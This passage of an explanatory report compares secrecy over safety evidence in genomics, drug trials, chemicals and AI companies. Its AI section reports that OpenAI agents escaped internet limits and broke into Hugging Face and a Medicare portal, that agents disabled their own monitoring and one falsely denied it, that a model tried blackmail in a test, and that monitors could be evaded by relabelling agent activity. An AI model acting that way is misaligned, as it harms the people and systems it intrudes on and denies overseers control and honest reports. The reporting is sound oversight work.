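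She then compared each gene with itself before and after the restriction ended. In simplified form, she estimated this equation:

*Y* = β × *C* + gene effect + year effect

*Y* is the number of papers about a gene in a given year. *C* is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 once it is public. As in the study of the seized German patents, the other two terms control for lasting differences between genes and changes common to all of them. Williams estimated β at −0.11, so Celera's restriction was associated with 0.11 fewer papers per gene each year, about 45% of the average. Papers did not cluster just after a gene became public, as they would have if researchers had finished their work earlier and waited to publish.

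For a third test, Williams looked only at Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research did not predict which genes would come first. Genes that waited the extra year soon attracted as many new papers as the others. But researchers had linked fewer of them to traits, and this gap remained through the end of the data. The results fit a pattern in which one more year of restriction delayed knowledge about a gene by a year.

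Academics could use Celera's data in their research, but those who hoped for a commercial product had to expect negotiations, which may help explain why the restriction had such a large effect. A company that had already developed a test would have been in a weak position to bargain over a licence. It could have negotiated before starting, but Celera might have overestimated how much the test would earn and asked for too much. Celera was also applying for gene patents, and researchers could not know which ones it would get.

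These comparisons cannot show how much research the restriction prevented overall. Some scientists may have switched from Celera's genes to free ones, so total research may have fallen by less than the gap between the two. Without Celera, the public project might also have taken longer to read all the genes. Williams suggests that a one-off payment to Celera in return for public data might have been better than letting it restrict access, but she does not try to judge whether the world was better off with the company.

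Gene patents may have done less harm than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no measurable effect on later research. The difference may arise because researchers can read what a patent's owner claims, or because the two studies covered different kinds of genes.

Celera's case suggests that even short delays in AI publishing could do lasting harm to outside research. If Google DeepMind holds back a paper for six months, outside researchers may stay about six months behind on that subject even after it appears. They may also discover the method themselves in the meantime, which would reduce both the harm to them and the benefit to Google.

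## Hidden safety data on drugs and chemicals

In 1998, SmithKline Beecham's medical affairs staff wrote a confidential plan to limit the commercial damage from two failed trials of paroxetine, one of the company's best-selling drugs. A year later, the company helped pay for the SNP Consortium's public map. It could still patent any medicines it developed with the map, but it had no such protection for paroxetine's sales against evidence that the drug did not work in teenagers.

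### Study 329

Paroxetine is an antidepressant, sold as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain. SmithKline Beecham began Study 329 in 1994 to test whether the drug helped adolescents. Doctors at 12 psychiatric centres gave 275 patients paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The company had specified in the trial's protocol which results would count. One of the two main measures was the change in a standard depression score, and the company considered a difference of 4 points large enough to matter to patients.

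Average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second trial, Study 377, patients on placebo did better than those on paroxetine. CMAJ (2004), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, obtained a company memo on how to handle these results. In it, staff proposed publishing the positive data from Study 329 and considered it "commercially unacceptable" to admit that the trials had not shown any benefit. A company spokeswoman told the journal that the memo was inconsistent with the facts and that the company had met all requirements for submitting safety data.

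The paper on Study 329 came out in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents. It relied on four measures that were not in the protocol, the only ones on which the drug clearly beat placebo. The company's full report on the trial contained tests on 28 measures. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on each of 28 independent measures, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. (Measures of depression overlap, so the true chance would be lower.)

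The company reported that it had chosen the extra measures before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* and repeatedly asked for a document confirming that timing, but never received one. Their calculations of the drug's benefit matched those in the company's full report. The error was therefore in how the journal article presented the trial, and doctors could read only the article.

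The article also made the harm hard to see by listing suicidal thoughts and gestures under "emotional lability". It reported five serious cases under that term among the 93 patients on paroxetine and one among those on placebo. Le Noury and colleagues recorded these events as suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and found further harmful events in patients' files that the company had not copied into its summary tables. They checked only 93 of the 275 files, because the company, by then part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), let them read the 77,000 pages only through a slow remote connection. They concluded that paroxetine was ineffective and unsafe for these patients. Some of the researchers acknowledged that they had joined the project because they already doubted the 2001 paper, so the team made its data available for others to check. GSK maintained that the paper reflected its authors' honest views.

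British regulators warned doctors in June 2003 not to prescribe paroxetine to anyone under 18. Across several trials, suicidal behaviour had been 1.5 to 3.2 times as common on the drug as on placebo.

No American law then required a company to publish its trials, so New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. He alleged that GSK had run at least five studies of paroxetine in children and adolescents and published only one (CNN/Money, 2004). California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline for Alleged Concealment* describes this as the first lawsuit to argue that suppressing negative results was illegal. The drug industry said its own policy already forbade suppressing them (Albert, 2004).

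GSK called the accusations "unfounded". Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), a law firm's publication, points out that GSK had given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented negative ones at medical conventions. But the FDA did not pass those results on to doctors, and few family doctors would have attended the conventions. GSK settled in August for $2.5 million. More importantly, it agreed to publish summaries of all its studies since December 2000 on its website. GSK was the first major drug maker to promise this, according to News On 6's *GlaxoSmithKline settles lawsuit, agrees to release negative data on antidepressant Paxil* (2004).

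A British criminal investigation ended in 2008 without a prosecution. The law had not clearly required a company to report safety findings from trials of an unapproved use, and Britain had never approved paroxetine for children. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay the American government $3 billion over its conduct with several drugs. The charges included promoting paroxetine for adolescents, and GSK also pleaded guilty to withholding safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia from the FDA.

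The journal that published the 2001 paper has still not retracted it. The journal attached its first warning, an "expression of concern", in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued for a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. The journal was still reviewing the paper the next month, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

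### Counting the missing trials

Study 329 could have been an exception. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) looked more broadly, comparing what the FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use in its application, and state in advance how it will measure success. It must then submit the results and the raw data, which FDA statisticians check, so the agency's files include failed trials. Turner, a former FDA medical reviewer, and his co-authors obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials in adults, with 12,564 patients. They searched databases for a matching article on each trial and asked the manufacturers when they found none.

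| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

These articles covered 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials, or 51%, to be positive. Of the 36 trials that did not succeed, only three appeared in a journal as unsuccessful. For 11 others, the article presented a favourable result as if it had been the main one, and nine of those articles left out the real main result.

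Turner and colleagues also measured how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They calculated the effect size by dividing the difference between the average results on drug and placebo by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. If the standard deviation is 8 points, as it was partway through Study 329, the drugs improved depression scores by about 2.5 points more than placebo in the FDA's data and 3.3 points more in the journals.

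Both missing trials and misleading articles contributed to the exaggeration. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone give an effect size of 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37. The way journals reported the published trials raised it further, to 0.41. By this rough calculation, a law that made companies publish every trial but let them choose which results to emphasise would have removed only about 60% of the exaggeration.

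The study does not show that the companies were always to blame, because journals may have rejected articles about failed trials, or researchers may not have bothered to write them. Turner and colleagues also counted a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article that covered several trials. When they combined all the trials of each drug, all 12 drugs still beat placebo, but by less than the journal articles suggested. The study covered only benefits, so it does not show how much evidence of side effects was missing.

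### From registration to published results

Medical journals acted before Congress did. In September 2004, three months after the New York lawsuit, a committee of leading editors announced that their journals would publish a trial only if its sponsor had listed it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and sponsors of trials already under way had until that September to register. The number of trials in the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from about 13,000 in May 2005 to about 23,000 in October.

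A registry entry lists what a trial will measure. If an article later features a different result, readers can notice the change, and if no article appears, they still know that the trial took place. But registration did not require anyone to release results. The editors' only sanction was to refuse to publish an article, which could not deter a company that wanted to hide a trial and had no article to submit.

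The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 went further by requiring sponsors to register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must also post the results, including harmful events, on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them. The act allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, so a sponsor that posts results a year late could in theory owe over $3.6 million.

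Sponsors and officials then disagreed for years about which trials the act covered. The government settled much of this with a rule published in September 2016 that took effect in January 2017. The rule also expanded the requirement to report results so that it covered trials of products the FDA had not approved, though a company still seeking approval can ask for a delay. In 2020 a federal judge decided that the government had wrongly excused many older trials of products that later won approval from reporting results.

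The law exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug's safety in people, and studies that only observe patients. The registry listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the reporting requirements do not apply to most of them.

Europe went beyond summaries by releasing the clinical study reports that companies write for regulators about each trial, which can be thousands of pages long. Goldacre, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmaceutical companies’ policies on access to trial data, results, and methods*, cite an estimate that these reports contain twice as much information on benefits and harms as journal articles do. The European Medicines Agency refused to release them until the European ombudsman ruled against it. It began providing them on request in 2010, and in October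 2016 it started publishing reports on new medicines without waiting for a request. It suspended most of this work at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023.

Journals have become more reliable since these reforms. In 2022 Turner and new co-authors repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported nearly half of the unsuccessful trials as unsuccessful, and they exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10. The sample was small, and journals and companies were also under more public pressure by then, so the laws may not explain all of the improvement.

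### Who obeyed the law

The first results under the 2016 rule were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%) and late for 964, leaving 1,523 (36%) with no reported results. The share reported on time had stopped improving in mid-2018.

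The latest official figure is only a little better. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. The two counts used somewhat different definitions, so the actual improvement may be smaller or larger.

Enforcement of trial reporting rules has been light. DeVito and colleagues saw no sign of it by 2019. The FDA sent 232 preliminary warnings from 2013 to April 2026, and eight formal notices of noncompliance from 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In March 2026 it also sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers. In October it sent two further noncompliance letters, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

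The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, who write for a law firm's blog, think most reporting failures have more ordinary causes, such as staff turnover or a sponsor going out of business. The 2020 study mostly supports them. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, even though universities usually have less to gain from hiding a bad result. Trials sponsored by the American government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it at all. Deliberate concealment could explain that pattern, but so could small firms abandoning a drug and closing.

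The law seems to make a difference even with weak enforcement. Among completed trials of one class of diabetes drugs, sponsors posted results for 110 of the 124 that the law covered but only 177 of the 687 that it didn't, according to *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The covered trials were probably more important to the companies, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

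Drug companies' voluntary promises to share trial results often left out trials of unapproved uses, such as Study 329, which had caused the scandal. Goldacre and colleagues examined the policies of 23 of the largest drug companies as of April 2016. All but one promised to share summary results, but only six included trials of unapproved medicines and unapproved uses.

### Keeping the recipe secret

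Drug companies object that trial documents contain trade secrets. Regulators respond by deciding separately who may see each kind of information, and some researchers want to copy this approach for AI.

| Information | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Sees it in confidence | Does not see it |
| Summary of trial results | Sees it | Sees it on a registry, normally within a year |
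| Clinical study report | Sees all of it | Sees a redacted version of many reports in Europe |
| Records of individual patients | Can ask for them | Does not see them, though companies let some approved researchers use them |

A company gives the regulator everything it needs to judge the drug, including the manufacturing process. The regulator's experts can then check whether a change in that process might make the drug less safe, without revealing the process to competitors. If the FDA approves the drug, it publishes its own reviews with the confidential passages removed. Turner and colleagues relied on such reviews.

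Before the European agency publishes a clinical study report, the company marks the passages it wants removed and explains how each one would help a competitor. The agency has the final say. It may agree to remove an unpublished laboratory method or a manufacturing detail, but it does not generally treat trial results as a commercial secret. Names and other details that could identify patients are also removed. In the first year, the agency published about 1.3 million pages and removed commercial information from about 130 of them (0.01%), so the results in these reports evidently reveal very little about how the drugs are made.

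American regulators have recently begun to release more information about drugs. When the FDA rejects a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and for decades it kept these letters confidential. Companies chose what to tell investors about them, and a 2015 FDA analysis found that their announcements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness (Studna 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*). The agency released more than 200 letters in 2025 and now publishes them routinely. It also plans to publish clinical study reports on approved drugs, as Europe does.

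### Did disclosure hurt drug companies?

Companies opposed disclosure partly because they feared that competitors would use the reports to design better trials or to win approval in countries that did not protect the original company's data. This fear was plausible, since competitors were among those asking for such reports. In 2013, AbbVie and InterMune sued the European agency to stop it from releasing reports on their drugs.

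A competitor can do less with published trial results than with a published manufacturing process. In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a copy of a drug cannot rely on the original maker's trial data for eight years after the original is approved, even if the data are public. American law gives most new small-molecule drugs five years of similar protection. These rules protect a company's investment in trials without keeping the results secret.

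European judges also asked companies for evidence of harm. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after the agency accepted some redactions, but other companies continued with theirs. In 2018 a European court ruled that companies must explain specifically how releasing each piece of information would harm them. The EU's highest court upheld that approach in 2020.

Many companies had already accepted more disclosure. Palmer reported in *Pharma Moves Toward Transparency* that American and European trade associations promised in 2013 that their members would share trial reports and patient data on request, although critics thought this did not go far enough. Goldacre and colleagues found that almost every element of good practice was already the policy of at least one company. A company would be unlikely to keep such a policy if it proved ruinous.

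Disclosure has not visibly harmed drug development as a whole. The FDA approved 18 new drugs in 2007 and 55 in 2023. Disclosure could still have discouraged some projects, because science and financing also changed greatly in those years, but any such effect was too small to stop approvals from growing.

A more serious objection is that publishing alarming results can harm patients who would have benefited from a drug. After the warnings about antidepressants in 2003 and 2004, doctors prescribed fewer of them to young people. Youth suicides in the United States rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, and some researchers blamed the warnings. Critics replied that most of the fall in prescriptions came after the rise, so it could not have caused it. The dispute is a reason to publish full results with careful advice, because withholding them would have left doctors unable to weigh the risk.

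Companies may also tell regulators less if they expect the information to be published. RAPS's *Expert* reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that the FDA breaks its own regulations when it publishes rejection letters for unapproved drugs. *Expert* adds that the practice may hinder discussions with companies. The routine release of these letters is too recent to show whether this is happening.

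### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFOA

Chemical companies faced much weaker rules than drug companies. From 1951 DuPont used PFOA, which it bought from 3M, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. DuPont's toxicologists knew by 1961 that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats. In 1975 two university scientists told 3M that they had found a similar compound in blood from blood banks. 3M then tested its own workers' blood and found high levels.

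In 1981 3M told DuPont that PFOA appeared to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont tested women who worked with the chemical and found that it had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her baby. Two of seven babies born to exposed workers had eye or facial defects, too few cases to establish the cause but enough to justify a proper study. In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water near the plant. It told neither the residents nor the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

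These findings had no bearing on how to make Teflon. A competitor could have read all of them without learning anything about DuPont's process.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The EPA did not learn what DuPont knew until 2001, when Robert Bilott told the agency. Bilott was a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill, and he had obtained the company's internal documents through the farmer's lawsuit.

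In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but the $16.5 million total equaled about three days of DuPont's profits that year. DuPont did not admit breaking the law and said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently. 3M had announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA. In 2006 it paid about $1.5 million over 244 alleged violations of the same act, which it had found in an audit of its own records.

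Private lawsuits cost DuPont far more. Under one settlement, it paid for a health study of about 69,000 people who lived near the plant. In 2012 the scientists who ran the study reported a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to about 3,500 people. If DuPont had reported its findings in the 1980s, such a study could have begun about 20 years earlier.

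### When the name of a chemical is secret

A drug company must test a medicine before selling it, so regulators know which test results they should receive. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies go on selling some 60,000 existing chemicals, including PFOA, without any new tests. Companies had to report a danger only if they found one, so they could avoid the trouble that bad results would bring by not testing. A duty to disclose may therefore discourage research into harm unless the law also requires tests.

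The act also let companies claim that information they gave the EPA was confidential. It denied this protection to most health and safety studies, much as European regulators later did with trial results. But companies could often keep the chemical's name secret, so the public might learn that a substance had damaged the livers of rats but not which substance it was. Companies had a commercial reason for this secrecy, since a new chemical's name could show competitors what to make.

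In 2005 Congress's audit office reported that about 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained some information the companies claimed was confidential. The EPA had to challenge doubtful claims one at a time, and it challenged about 14 a year. Claims were easy to make, so companies had little reason to consider whether the information was really a trade secret.

Congress tightened the rules on chemical companies' confidentiality claims in 2016. Companies must now justify most claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. Doctors and state officials can obtain confidential information if they need it to treat a patient or respond to a danger, provided they keep it confidential. These rules would not have exposed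 the danger of PFOA, because DuPont never gave the EPA its most worrying results.

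## Safety and secrecy at AI companies

AI developers cannot always separate safety findings from methods as easily as DuPont could have with PFOA, because some developers think the methods for building more capable models are themselves dangerous.

### Withholding methods because they are dangerous

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it had little to sell. It promised to publish most of its research for the time being, but predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety research to become more important.

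In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It therefore released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and held back the training data and code. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

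By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which it did not consider good enough to rely on alone. Despite the delay, two recent graduates of Brown University had released their own copy of the largest version in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They could do this because OpenAI's paper described the model's design and how the company had chosen its training text. OpenAI had withheld the weights and published much of the method, whereas many developers of open-weight models now do the opposite.

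GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, so the delay may have prevented no harm. OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019, and the nine-month wait did outside researchers fairly little harm. The longer-term effect was larger, because OpenAI did not release the weights of another large language model until August 2025. By the time of GPT-4, it was citing competition as well as safety as reasons for secrecy.

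Nuclear physicists had faced a similar choice 80 years earlier. After the discovery of fission in December 1938, Leo Szilard saw that a splitting uranium nucleus might release enough neutrons to split others and make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in the United States and France to keep their neutron measurements from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in March 1939, and the Americans then published too.

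A second attempt to withhold uranium research worked better. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley reported the discovery of element 93, a step towards discovering plutonium, and British scientists protested against the publication. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist on the National Research Council, organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on uranium. The committee asked authors to delay publishing papers it thought were sensitive. The journal recorded the date it received each paper so that the author would not lose credit for the discovery. One delayed paper, on making a new nuclear fuel from ordinary uranium, appeared in 1946.

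The secrecy may have slowed Germany down. Enrico Fermi's group in New York did not publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since cost also influenced the German choice. The secrecy also aroused suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

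### Is it safety or competition?

The best argument for withholding AI methods is that publishing them can help every competitor, including careless ones, improve its models faster and leave governments less time to prepare. A company also cannot take back a published technique that turns out to be dangerous. Even a delay of a few months could help if developers used the time to improve their safeguards.

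Anthropic used this argument in late 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, had measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and refused to give the full version to a committee of the British Parliament that asked for it. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also accelerate other AI developers.

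As with the GPT-4 report, an outsider cannot tell whether the company kept its research secret for safety or for competitive reasons. The physicists of 1940 had no such conflict of interest, since they had nothing to sell and gave up early recognition for their work. They also submitted their papers to a committee, while each AI company decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish. Every company would like to believe it is more careful than its rivals, and the argument from speed works best if that is true of the company keeping the secret.

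A company's motives are easier to judge when safety and profit conflict. A developer that worries about danger should be willing to hold back a profitable product or publish a finding that makes its product look bad. It should also be willing to explain dangerous methods in confidence to someone who does not compete with it. Anthropic gave METR such an explanation but refused to give Parliament one. A parliamentary committee is not a competitor either, though it may be less able to protect technical secrets. White accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

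### Who may publish an evaluator's findings

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

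The talks concerned "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The companies feared that the evaluators would take secrets to a competitor. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

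*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Reuters' sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

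Anthropic understandably wants to check the work of new firms, since an inexperienced evaluator can misread a test. But a company can also remove criticism from a report that needs its approval.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic admitted that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

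METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of letting AI do AI research relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected to the size and wording of the survey, among other things, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic issued another risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

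Readers could learn METR's opinions but not check many of the reasons for them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the October assessment of research speed, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say when information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

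METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have read it differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Scientists don't yet have settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and they need to see the evidence to develop them. FDA statisticians, by contrast, can apply long-established methods to a drug trial.

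The European drug regulator found very little commercial information to remove from trial reports. Anthropic had a better reason to remove more, because METR was studying the speed of Anthropic's research, which is itself a commercial secret. Most safety tests should need fewer cuts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at Anthropic. Changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. A competitor could learn about this flaw and fix it in its own systems without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

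*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep the final say over the text. Companies could remove only narrow kinds of sensitive information, and evaluators would state whether the cuts affect their conclusions. Amodei has proposed somewhat similar limits, under which a company could remove commercially sensitive information but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. This distinction may be hard to apply, since almost any bad safety result could cost a company sales. In European drug regulation, an official decides such disputes.

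Charnock and colleagues also discuss an "exit clause", which would let a company block publication of an evaluator's findings but not the news that an evaluation had taken place. More companies might then agree to be evaluated, but the public would see the favourable findings and miss many of the others, as doctors did with antidepressant trials.

Other industries have inspectors who do not need a company's invitation. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and government examiners are permanently present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and could choose different ones for the next evaluation.

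### Incidents and a disputed dismissal

Companies learn about some dangers only when something goes wrong. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). OpenAI may only have reported more incidents than its competitors, not had more of them.

During an internal test, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, but could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the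 investigation's scope and terms.

Disclosure of safety incidents has sometimes been slow. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Publishing these incidents caused OpenAI some embarrassment but revealed little about how it trains models.

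OpenAI was also in a dispute over what its staff could tell outsiders. On 9 October it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers denied this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

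The public evidence does not settle who is right. Any company with trade secrets would act against employees who mishandled them, but a company could also use such rules to punish inconvenient contact with an evaluator. Both may affect other employees in a similar way. Staff who don't know what they may safely tell an evaluator will probably say less, and embedded evaluators rely partly on staff interviews to learn what the company's documents leave out.

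### Do companies hoard safety research?

Some AI safety researchers worry that companies also keep useful safety techniques to themselves. A developer that finds a way to stop its model from misleading customers can keep the technique secret and advertise a more reliable product than its competitors. The competitors' models then go on misleading people, and researchers elsewhere may spend months rediscovering the technique.

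This incentive is weaker for the largest dangers. A business customer gains directly from a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. But it gains almost nothing by choosing a supplier whose models are slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because everyone shares that benefit whether they are customers or not. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to develop techniques for preventing catastrophes or to keep them secret.

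Publishing a problem can also hurt the company that does it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test, and many news articles focused on Anthropic's model. Later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. After such coverage, a manager might prefer to keep the next such result private.

The evidence that companies hoard safety research is thin. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work went unpublished, and Google DeepMind staff have complained about reviews of papers that could make its products look bad. Other accounts come mostly from unnamed employees, and some of these employees say they are generally free to publish. Work can also go unpublished because writing a paper takes time and many results are minor. The large AI companies publish a great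 deal of safety research, but nobody outside them knows how much they leave unpublished.

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the self-driving car industry for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) and found that companies withheld crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The advantage may be larger for self-driving cars than for AI, because buyers and regulators already judge the cars by their safety.

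A safety technique can also be commercially valuable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. They hoped it would help AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A company that withheld a similar technique today could reasonably claim to be protecting a trade secret, even if its safety researchers reasonably objected that other companies needed it.

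### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documents about the model's design, training and computing, which are available to officials on request but not to the public. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

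A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. They publish a summary of the safety report only where this is needed to assess or reduce a risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

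California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to make more information public. Its fullest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company must publish its general approach to catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model of that size, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets from these documents, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

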